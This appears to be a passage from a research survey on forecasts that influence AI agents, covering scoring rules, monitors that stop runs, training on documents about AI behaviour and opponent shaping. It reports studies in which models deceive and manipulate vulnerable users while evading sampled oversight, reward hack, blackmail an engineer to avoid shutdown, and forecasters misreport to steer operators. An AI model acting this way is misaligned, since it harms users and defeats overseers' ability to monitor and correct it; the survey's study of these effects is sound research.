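When a forecast is accurate, changing it slightly barely reduces its accuracy, because the inaccuracy term is flat at its minimum. The change also makes one outcome more likely and the other less likely, and one of them usually scores better. At a forecast of 60%, the loss is 0.16 if the run succeeds and 0.36 if it fails. Raising the forecast by one percentage point makes success half a percentage point more likely, which lowers the expected loss by 0.005 × (0.36 − 0.16), or 0.001.

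Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proves that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem when the probability moves towards the forecast, as it does here. The exception is an original probability of exactly 50%, where both outcomes score the same. Chan then adds an audit whose expected penalty grows with the distance between the report and the original probability. If the penalty is (k/2)(q − 0.6)², the best report for our agent is 0.6 + 0.1/k, up to a maximum of 1. A heavier penalty therefore reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. With k = 1 the forecaster reports 70%, and with k = 10 it reports 61%.

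Paying the same amount for every forecast and relying only on the audit penalty makes 60% the best report. But to judge how far a report is from the truth, the auditor then needs the estimate that the operator wanted from the forecaster. Chan also finds it unclear how anyone could impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

Chan counts a report as honest if it equals the event's probability before any forecast was published. This can be a poor standard, because publishing a forecast can change the probability. In Chan's second model, extreme forecasts push the probability towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. An event with an original probability of 90% happens only 64% of the time after a forecast of 90%. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) instead use self-consistency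 as the standard, meaning that a report should equal the probability after it is published. They prove that, for smooth reaction functions drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

They also limit how large the error can be. Under squared error, the gap between the best-scoring report and the resulting probability is at most the steepest slope of the reaction multiplied by the report's distance from 50%, so a slope of one half allows a gap of up to 25 percentage points. If our agent's original success rate were 51%, the best report would be 100% and the agent would succeed 75.5% of the time, a gap of 24.5 points. But the loss would fall only from 0.250 to 0.245, so a forecaster that learns from noisy scores might never discover the advantage of reporting 100%.

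For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to make the gap between the forecast and the event's actual probability arbitrarily small, using a scoring rule whose penalties for misreporting grow exponentially with the forecast. For the original agent, such a rule could lower the highest-scoring forecast to 62%, with a success rate of 61%. But the penalty for the same small misreport would then be about 4,000 times as large near 67% as near 50%, so training would largely neglect accuracy at lower probabilities. They prove that every rule that guarantees a small gap has very uneven penalties, and that no rule can guarantee one when there are three or more possible outcomes, as when forecasting which of 20 tools an agent will call.

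Even the exponential rule favours some self-consistent forecasts over others. The agent in the previous section could settle at a failure rate of 10%, 50% or 90%, and the rule would favour either 10% or 90%. The designer can choose which of the two it favours, but the forecaster still has a stake in how often the agent fails.

### Whether training teaches influence

A forecaster trained on an old log can't affect the outcomes in it, so ordinary gradient training improves its accuracy on data treated as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that when repeated retraining settles on a self-consistent forecast, it does not do so because that forecast scores better.

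Reinforcement learning reinforces any behaviour that raises the reward. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes language-model forecasters that developers train this way, with proper scores as the reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the known outcome of an event to score forecasts for several earlier dates. A forecaster cannot influence an event that ended before training began. But if its forecasts reached people or agents who could still change the outcome, the same reward would favour influencing it.

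*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways a forecaster could come to exploit its influence. It might search over possible reports for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might keep the forecasters with the best records, even if they earned those records by influencing outcomes. A forecaster trained only on past events might also generalise badly once its reports have effects.

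In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran an early test of the effect of selection. In one task, a learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. In a second task, cooperating reduced the current reward by half a point and raised the next one by one point. The learner was supposed to maximise only the current reward, so it should never have cooperated.

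Learners trained by ordinary gradient methods almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to give up accuracy or reward now for an easier task later. The scoring formula had not changed, but learners that had already made their own task easier scored better when they were compared. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept making the same trade in three of five runs, so selection was not the only cause.

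Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts what users will click. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and drove the mix of users towards a single type sooner. They built both kinds of change into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can amplify them. As a remedy, they rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that any change one learner caused would benefit another. The rotation worked well in the two small tasks but failed in the news simulation.

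Language models showed related behaviour in later experiments. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target those users and behave well with the rest, which an operator who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily miss. Because the models were rewarded for approval, the experiment is only indirect evidence about forecasters rewarded for accuracy.

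A model that forecasts whether its own answer is correct has complete control over the outcome. Under squared error alone, it could answer wrongly on purpose, report 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding one point for a correct answer. If the model has a probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is

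p − p(1 − p) = p²,

so a better answer always pays more. The logarithmic score does not work here. With natural logarithms, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer.

In experiments with a small Qwen model, the combined reward cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03 on questions that require several facts. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. The fix requires the developer to know which outcome is desirable, which is easy for a quiz answer but harder for most events people want to forecast.

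### Forecasting each response separately

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each way people might respond to it. In the previous section, an operator turned on a safeguard whenever the forecast of failure exceeded 50%, and no single probability could be correct. The conditional forecast "100% without the safeguard, 0% with it" is correct whatever the operator does.

Boeken and colleagues call a target forecast-invariant if, once the response is known, the forecast makes no further difference:

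P( outcome | response, forecast ) = P( outcome | response ).

This holds only if the recorded response covers every way the forecast can affect the outcome. If the agent reads its own risk score, or a worried operator gives it a hint, recording only "stopped" or "continued" is not enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but not about the dishes, and the forecaster can still influence what the professor orders.

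Hidden causes of both the response and the outcome create another problem. Suppose an operator overrides a high risk score only after noticing that the agent's code looks good. Runs that continue after a high score will then succeed unusually often, so the forecast still carries information about the outcome even when the response is known. To remove this dependence, the operator would also have to record the judgement about the code. Boeken and colleagues prove that, when one knows only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the recorded variables separate the forecast from the outcome in this way. They admit that this condition may be hard to justify in practice.

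Even then, the forecaster may gain by choosing which response occurs. Suppose agent A would fix a certain bug with probability 50% and agent B with probability 25%, and the operator uses whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead the operator to choose A, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the operator chooses B, which lowers the expected error to 0.19 but halves the chance of fixing the bug. The forecast for B is correct, and nobody tests the false forecast for A because the operator doesn't use A. This example adapts one that Boeken and colleagues take from Othman and Sandholm.

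Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, even when the target is forecast-invariant. They and Hudson describe several ways around the result:

- The operator can reward the forecaster mainly for fixing the bug, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small to outweigh the difference in value between any two responses. This requires putting a value on every outcome, and the forecaster then has a direct stake in the result.
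- The operator can charge only for inaccuracy and ignore unpredictability. If a share s of n runs succeed after the same forecast q, the expression (q − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1) estimates the inaccuracy without bias. Rerunning a frozen agent can supply the n outcomes. The forecaster no longer gains by lying about A, but it doesn't lose either, since A never runs.
- The operator can score two forecasters against each other, giving each the difference between their scores. If the second reports 50% for A and the operator trusts the higher forecast, A runs. The first forecaster's expected error is 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so the lie costs the first forecaster 0.09. Making the outcome more predictable helps both equally, so it cancels out.

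Hudson's proof for competing forecasters assumes that they all know the true probabilities. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, competition kept forecasts accurate across all the actions. A single forecaster trained to exploit its influence became less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Hudson built the chance to exploit influence into the training, so the simulation tests competition as a remedy but doesn't show how often the problem would arise.

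### When a monitor hides the outcome

The most common case is a monitor that stops runs it predicts will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues list several recent examples. One restarts unpromising runs and saves 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens, while wrongly flagging 5% of successful runs.

Suppose a monitor flags 400 of 1,000 runs, and 240 of those would have failed. Of the other 600, 60 fail. If the monitor stops every flagged run, the log lacks their outcomes and shows a failure rate of 10%, so a forecaster retrained on it would learn that failure is rare. Recording the stopped runs as failures would also be misleading, because it would hide the monitor's 160 false alarms. The log shows only that between 60 and 460 of the 1,000 runs would have failed without the monitor.

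To recover the missing information, the operator can let a random tenth of the flagged runs continue. About 40 runs continue and 24 of them fail. Each represents ten flagged runs, so the estimate is 240 failures among the flagged runs and 300 overall, or 30%. In general, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × Σ ( 1/πᵢ ),

where N is the number of runs, the sum covers the observed failures, and πᵢ is the probability that the operator allowed run i to finish. Here πᵢ is 1 for unflagged runs and 0.1 for flagged ones. Leaving out the weights would give 84 failures in 640 completed runs, or 13%.

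The choice of which flagged runs to continue has to be random. If an engineer picks the ones that look promising, the estimated failure rate among flagged runs will be too low. With 40 continued runs, the estimate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. Reducing this to five points takes nearly 400 runs.

The weights also affect the forecaster's incentives. Consider a run with a 50% chance of failure. An honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster reports 90% and the monitor stops the run, nobody can score the forecast, so the forecaster can reduce its loss by getting difficult runs stopped. A 90% forecast has an expected squared error of 0.41, but if the monitor lets a tenth of such runs continue, the average loss is still only 0.1 × 0.41, or 0.041. Multiplying the loss on each continued run by ten raises the average to 0.41, which makes the honest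 forecast the better choice. Boeken and colleagues attribute this weighting to Chen and colleagues' 2011 work on decision markets. The operator must know the probability of continuing to apply it, so the monitor should set that probability itself and record it.

Getting this information from a coding agent in a sandbox takes mostly computing time, and in the example the operator also gets back 16 successful runs. Without it, nobody can tell whether the monitor is helping. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) tested a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 that either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On one set of questions, it left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged at best and reduced MiniMax-M2.1's from 64% to at most 38.5%.

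They ran the same tasks with and without intervention. If p is the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failures that become successes and d the share of successes that become failures, the success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d.

In a pilot with 50 household tasks, the agent's failure rate (p) was about 89%, and intervening rescued 12% of failures (r) and ruined 56% of successes (d), which gives a gain of roughly 4.5 points. The largest statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 points. The separate values of r and d can mislead, because an agent's result can change between two runs without any intervention. If every run had an independent 11% chance of success, repeating the tasks would appear to rescue 11% of failures and ruin 89% of successes. The overall change in success rate doesn't have this problem, and Vasudev and colleagues are right to recommend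 measuring it before deployment.

Letting randomly chosen flagged runs continue becomes unacceptable when the predicted failure is serious and irreversible. If a monitor flags 100 runs a day and 30 of them would delete customer data, letting a tenth continue means about three deletions a day. Letting fewer continue reduces the harm, but also provides less information. If one flagged run in 1,000 continues, it takes 40,000 flagged runs to observe 40 outcomes, about 12 of them deletions. Hudson also doubts that people can commit in advance to taking a very bad action at random, even with a small probability.

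An operator can instead continue dangerous runs in an isolated copy of the environment. This prevents the damage, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the copy matches the real environment. Differences between simulated and real environments caused the largest errors in OpenAI's replays of old conversations. The operator can also randomise only among flagged runs whose worst plausible result is tolerable. The weights then correct the estimate for those runs, but they provide no information about runs that had no chance of continuing.

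## Training a system on predictions of its own behaviour

Stopping a run because of a forecast leaves the target's weights and instructions unchanged, but forecasts can also be used to change them. Developers may train a model on text about how AI systems behave, reward an agent for being easy to forecast, or put its usual next step in its prompt. An agent that is still learning may also forecast how another agent will learn, and act to change what that agent learns.

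| Where the forecast enters | What researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Documents about how AI systems behave | Misaligned choices, reward hacking and blackmail in tests |
| Reward | A penalty for unpredictable behaviour | Reward earned and bits used |
| Learning rule | A term for another agent's next update | Cooperation and payoffs |
| Prompt | A summary of what usually comes next | Mostly the accuracy of forecasts |

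### Documents about how AI systems behave

A language model that has only been pretrained predicts how text continues. If the text describes an AI assistant facing a decision, the model writes what such an assistant would probably do, and if the model's output controls a tool, that prediction becomes an action. Text about how AI systems behave could therefore change what the model does, even if the text contains no examples to copy.

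Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this idea at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write documents about two fictional worlds, one where Claude reward hacks whenever it can and one where it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but did not demonstrate it. The researchers then trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, using 149.9 million tokens for the first world and 92.3 million for the second.

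In their largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. Most of the other models changed in the same directions, but one did not hack more after the first set and another did not hack less after the second. The second set also unintentionally made the largest model mention maximising reward more often in its written reasoning, in 2.2% of cases, up from 0.5%. This was probably because some of the documents discussed reward to make the point that honest work earns the most.

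In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary web text, and another used web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two used ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. In one model's documents the AI systems chose the misaligned option, and in the other's they chose the aligned one. The test had 4,174 scenarios with two options each, where the misaligned option offered something useful, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any further training.

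| Training text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had a large effect, which extended to scenarios they did not cover. The evidence that predictions of misbehaviour fulfil themselves is much weaker. The misaligned documents raised the score by only six percentage points, from 45% to 51%, and did not raise it on the other scenarios. A model that picked options at random would score 50%, so both scores may reflect little preference either way.

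The documents were also not self-consistent forecasts. A model trained on documents that always showed AI systems choosing the misaligned option chose it about half the time. Tice and colleagues did not test mixtures of documents, but suppose the rate of misaligned choices rises in a straight line from 9% to 51% as the share of misaligned documents rises from zero to 100%. If developers described the ordinary model accurately, with 45% misaligned documents, the next model would choose the misaligned option 28% of the time. Accurate documents about that model would lower the rate to 21%, and further rounds would settle near 16%. At that point the description would be performatively stable, meaning that a model trained on it would behave as described.

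### Persistence through later training

Developers normally follow pretraining with post-training, which teaches a model to act as an assistant. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, realistic post-training removed nearly all of the most serious effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that grade a program, and the remaining differences were much smaller. But the documents could still affect what a model learned later. Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking reasoning and trained them on tasks that rewarded hacking. The models previously trained on the pro-hacking documents developed considerably more of this reasoning than the others.

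Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse responses. With a prompt asking the assistant to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the one trained on aligned documents chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on misaligned documents chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct a behaviour that the model already represents clearly. However, when the misaligned documents came only near the end of pretraining, the increase in misaligned choices remained after post-training.

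Adding the aligned documents only in a final stage took 500 million synthetic tokens, about a tenth as many as including them throughout pretraining. After post-training, the model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time when the documents were added in the final stage, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so this difference could be due to chance.

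Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report similar benefits in much more capable models at Anthropic. They tested models in fictional situations where the model could do something harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They suspected that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how the model should behave. The stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

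OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tried the method of Tice and colleagues on a model similar to o4-mini. According to a summary in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the effects tended to disappear during reasoning training and brought no clear improvement in realistic tests. These results may not conflict with those of Kutasov and colleagues, whose reinforcement learning tasks targeted harmlessness and so trained the model towards the same behaviour as the documents, while OpenAI's reinforcement learning targeted capabilities.

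Baines and colleagues also showed in their own experiments that later training can easily override such documents. In their fictional world, an AI dispatcher chooses crews for trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by minimising cost. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions where both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning decisions (2%) favoured profit over the charter, it did so only 13% of the time.

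This is a serious problem for forecasting the model's behaviour, because the two versions described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation. A log of the model's decisions would have revealed the difference, but asking the model what it would do or reading the 190 million tokens would not.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Even when every fine-tuning example followed the charter, GLM-4.5-Air applied two rules missing from those examples only 53% of the time, up from 19% without the charter documents. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without worked examples. Most of these results come from one training run per condition in an invented world, and companies may have better unpublished methods. The results are still strong evidence that training a model on descriptions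 of good behaviour, even repeated across millions of tokens, does not guarantee that it will behave that way.

### From synthetic documents to the web

The documents in these experiments were much more numerous and concentrated than similar material on the web is likely to be. Tice and colleagues' 1% amounted to about 2,800 documents for each scenario it covered. Hu and colleagues put all their documents at the end of pretraining, and they acknowledge that this made the claims artificially prominent. An effect under these conditions does not show that scattered science fiction and essays expressing worry about AI make AI systems misbehave.

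The best reply is Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment, because it removed text that came from the web. Removing the 9.3% of pretraining data that the filter flagged lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, so discussion of AI on the web seems to affect this test. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the experiment can't show that predictions of misbehaviour were responsible. The rate may also have fallen because a model trained on little text about AI fails to infer why deceiving its developers would be useful.

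Anthropic documented one accident in the system card for Claude Opus 4. An early version of the model sometimes behaved as if it were in a fictional experiment and had been told to protect the interests of an invented chicken company. The pretraining data had included about 150,000 public transcripts of that experiment, without the prompts that explained the fiction. Published text about a model's behaviour can therefore affect a later model unintentionally. But these transcripts demonstrated the behaviour instead of predicting it, and they shared a distinctive format. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that they influenced the model more broadly, and further training removed most of the problem.

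The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that a more capable model could recognise large amounts of synthetic text as fabricated and come to distrust the developers who wrote it. One reply cites research in which a source's stated reliability made little difference to how well documents implanted beliefs. The post's author answers that this research used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in the work by Tice and colleagues. The discussion also includes a suggestion to tell the model that the stories are synthetic. This might not weaken the training much, since the stories used by Kutasov and colleagues were clearly fictional and still improved behaviour. There is no evidence yet that models develop this distrust.

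Models also write about themselves, and that text can end up in training data. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers collected self-descriptions from a version of GPT-4.1 that narrow fine-tuning had made misaligned. Training the original model on these descriptions made it misaligned too, but training it on its own self-descriptions had no similar effect. It is unclear whether the content of the descriptions caused the misalignment, because, as the researchers note, models can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits.

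If warnings about AI do affect models, developers might be able to limit the effect without deleting the warnings. Young describes an experiment in which a 120-billion-parameter model was trained on documents saying that AI systems can be misaligned in a special mode, indicated by a new token, but are otherwise aligned. The model reportedly became misaligned in that mode but not otherwise.

### Rewarding predictability

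A developer who wants an agent to be easier to forecast can make that part of its reward. A natural measure is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the agent's next step that remains once its past is known. For the toy agent with 10% slips, it equals the best possible cross-entropy, 0.47 bits per step. The agent then maximises

average reward − λ × entropy rate,

where λ sets the price of a bit.

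Suppose a coding agent's tests pass half the time. If the agent responds to the result, it gets a reward of 1, but anyone who hasn't seen the result has only a 50% chance of predicting its next action. If it always does the same thing, it gets 0.5 and is perfectly predictable. With a penalty of λ for unpredictability, responding scores 1 − λ, so once λ is above 0.5, the agent scores higher by ignoring its tests, even though this halves its reward.

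If the observer can see the test results, however, the responsive agent is also perfectly predictable and incurs no penalty. A developer therefore needs to decide what the observer will know before deciding which uncertainty to penalise.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, charge an agent for the information it takes from its observations. The agent compresses each new observation s′ into an internal summary z′. A model, m, tries to predict that summary from the previous summary z and the action a. The reward for each step becomes

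r + λ × [ log m( z′ | z, a ) − log φ( z′ | s′ ) ],

where φ is the probability that the agent's encoder gives to the summary after seeing the observation. If the observation adds nothing to what the model expected, the two terms cancel. Otherwise, the average penalty is the amount of new information. The agent can reduce the penalty by paying less attention to what it sees, or by steering towards situations where it already knows what will come next.

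With a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, this agent earned up to five times as much reward as one trained with a standard method of compression. Both agents were under the same limit, so the comparison doesn't show how much reward an agent loses by being predictable. Limiting information can't raise the highest achievable reward, but it can help in practice, and the researchers found that their agents coped better with disturbances. The bits measure surprise to the agent's own model, so an outside observer who can't see the internal summaries may find the agent harder to forecast.

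Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, penalise the uncertainty of the whole trajectory, measured by its entropy rate, which is closer to what an outside observer sees. They show that the entropy rate can be treated as an average of penalties at each step and that a learned model of the environment can be used to estimate them. In tasks inspired by robots working near people, their agents became more predictable and still earned close to the best possible reward. The penalty also covers randomness in the environment, so an agent may avoid a busy corridor even if its own choices there would be easy to predict.

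For language models, the closest example is the reward Damani and colleagues gave for correct answers with honest confidence, because its p(1 − p) term, where p is the probability of a correct answer, penalises unpredictability. Without the extra point for a correct answer, an agent that always fails would score as well as one that always succeeds. More generally, penalising whatever a monitor flags can reduce the number of flags without reducing the behaviour itself.

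### Forecasting how another agent will learn

When two learning agents play each other repeatedly, each can forecast the other's next move and also how the other will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent forecasts the other's next learning update and accounts for its own influence on that update.

Let x and y be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes x in the direction that raises V₁, treating y as fixed. LOLA assumes that the second agent is an ordinary learner with step size η, so its next update will be

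Δy = η × ∂V₂/∂y.

The first agent therefore tries to maximise its payoff after that update, which is approximately

V₁( x, y + Δy ) ≈ V₁( x, y ) + Δy × ∂V₁/∂y.

Differentiating with respect to x gives three terms:

∂V₁/∂x + η × ( ∂V₁/∂y ) × ( ∂²V₂/∂x∂y ) + Δy × ( ∂²V₁/∂x∂y ).

The first term is the ordinary gradient. LOLA adds the second term, in which ∂²V₂/∂x∂y measures how a change in x alters the direction in which the other agent learns, and ∂V₁/∂y how much the first agent benefits from that. LOLA leaves out the third term, which does not involve changing the other agent's update.

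As an example, suppose that helping costs the helper 1 and gives the other agent 3. Agent 2 helps with probability y, and agent 1 returns any help it gets with probability x. The payoffs are then

V₁ = 3y − xy and V₂ = 3xy − y.

When x and y are both 0.5, the ordinary gradient for agent 1 is −0.5 because returning help reduces its payoff, so an ordinary learner becomes less generous. With η = 0.1, the LOLA term is 0.1 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.75. The total is +0.25, so a LOLA agent returns help more often, which teaches agent 2 that helping increases its own payoff. If agent 2 learned more slowly, with η below about 0.067, a LOLA agent would also become less generous.

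Foerster and colleagues tested this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, but a player scores highest by defecting while the other cooperates. Two ordinary learners mostly defected and averaged close to −2. Two LOLA agents usually learned something like tit for tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, and averaged close to −1.

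LOLA requires the other agent's payoffs, parameters and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the parameters from the other agent's past actions, so a log of those actions can be used to influence the agent as well as to forecast its behaviour. LOLA led to cooperation here, but its formula does not favour cooperation. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) removed the need for a formula by training an agent on the rewards it collects over the whole course of the other agent's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, their agent learned to exploit ordinary learners.

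Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted this approach to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Their agents steered other learning agents into exploitable behaviour in competitive games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and improved joint results in cooperative ones. The games were very small, with simple choices, and the other model's weights kept changing during play. Most deployed models have frozen weights, so η is zero and the LOLA term disappears. An agent that keeps notes between encounters might still be open to similar influence, but these experiments didn't test that.

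### Putting the usual next step in the prompt

A forecast can influence an agent without training if the harness writes it into the prompt. In a June 2026 article, Cho and colleagues present this as one use of their state machine, which looks up the agent's current state and inserts the most likely next actions into the prompt as a memory of how such work usually proceeds.

"Predicting the next step with a small model of the agent's states" measured how often a language model named the step that came next in an old recording. This tests forecasting, but it doesn't show what an agent given the same prompt would do in a new run, or whether it would complete more tasks. The forecasts were slightly more accurate when the summary covered failed runs, so an agent that followed the forecasts could repeat old mistakes.

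The effect on behaviour would probably depend on what the prompt contains. Suppose an agent runs its tests after 60% of its edits. If the prompt names only the most common next step, and the agent follows it a quarter of the time and otherwise acts as before, the share rises to 70% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6). Because the forecast has made testing more frequent, the next log will contain more of it, and a forecaster built from that log will give testing a higher probability.

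Showing the full probabilities would avoid this in some cases but could still do harm. Suppose risky and trivial edits are equally common, and the agent tests after 90% of the risky ones and 30% of the trivial ones. If the machine puts both in the same state, its forecast for each is the average, 60%. An agent that moves halfway towards that forecast will test after 75% of risky edits and 45% of trivial ones. The overall rate is still 60%, so the forecast stays perfectly calibrated while the agent gets worse at deciding when a test is needed.

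Some studies measure the effect of putting past behaviour in the prompt, but they don't use forecasts of this kind. "Agent Workflow Memory" (2024) reported a 51.1% relative increase in successful web-browsing tasks on WebArena, but its prompts contained recommendations based on what had worked, not predictions based on what the agent usually did. ProbGuard's warnings also changed an agent's behaviour, but they described a danger to avoid. Neither result shows whether reading an honest forecast of its next step makes an agent more likely to take that step.

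Researchers could also answer this by rerunning an agent from the same prefix, a method that can also measure its reaction function. They would compare runs with the real forecast, no forecast, and a forecast taken from an unrelated state. If the agent took the action named in the unrelated forecast more often when shown that forecast than when shown none, it would be following the prompt even when the forecast made no sense. Task success in the same runs would show whether the real forecast helped.
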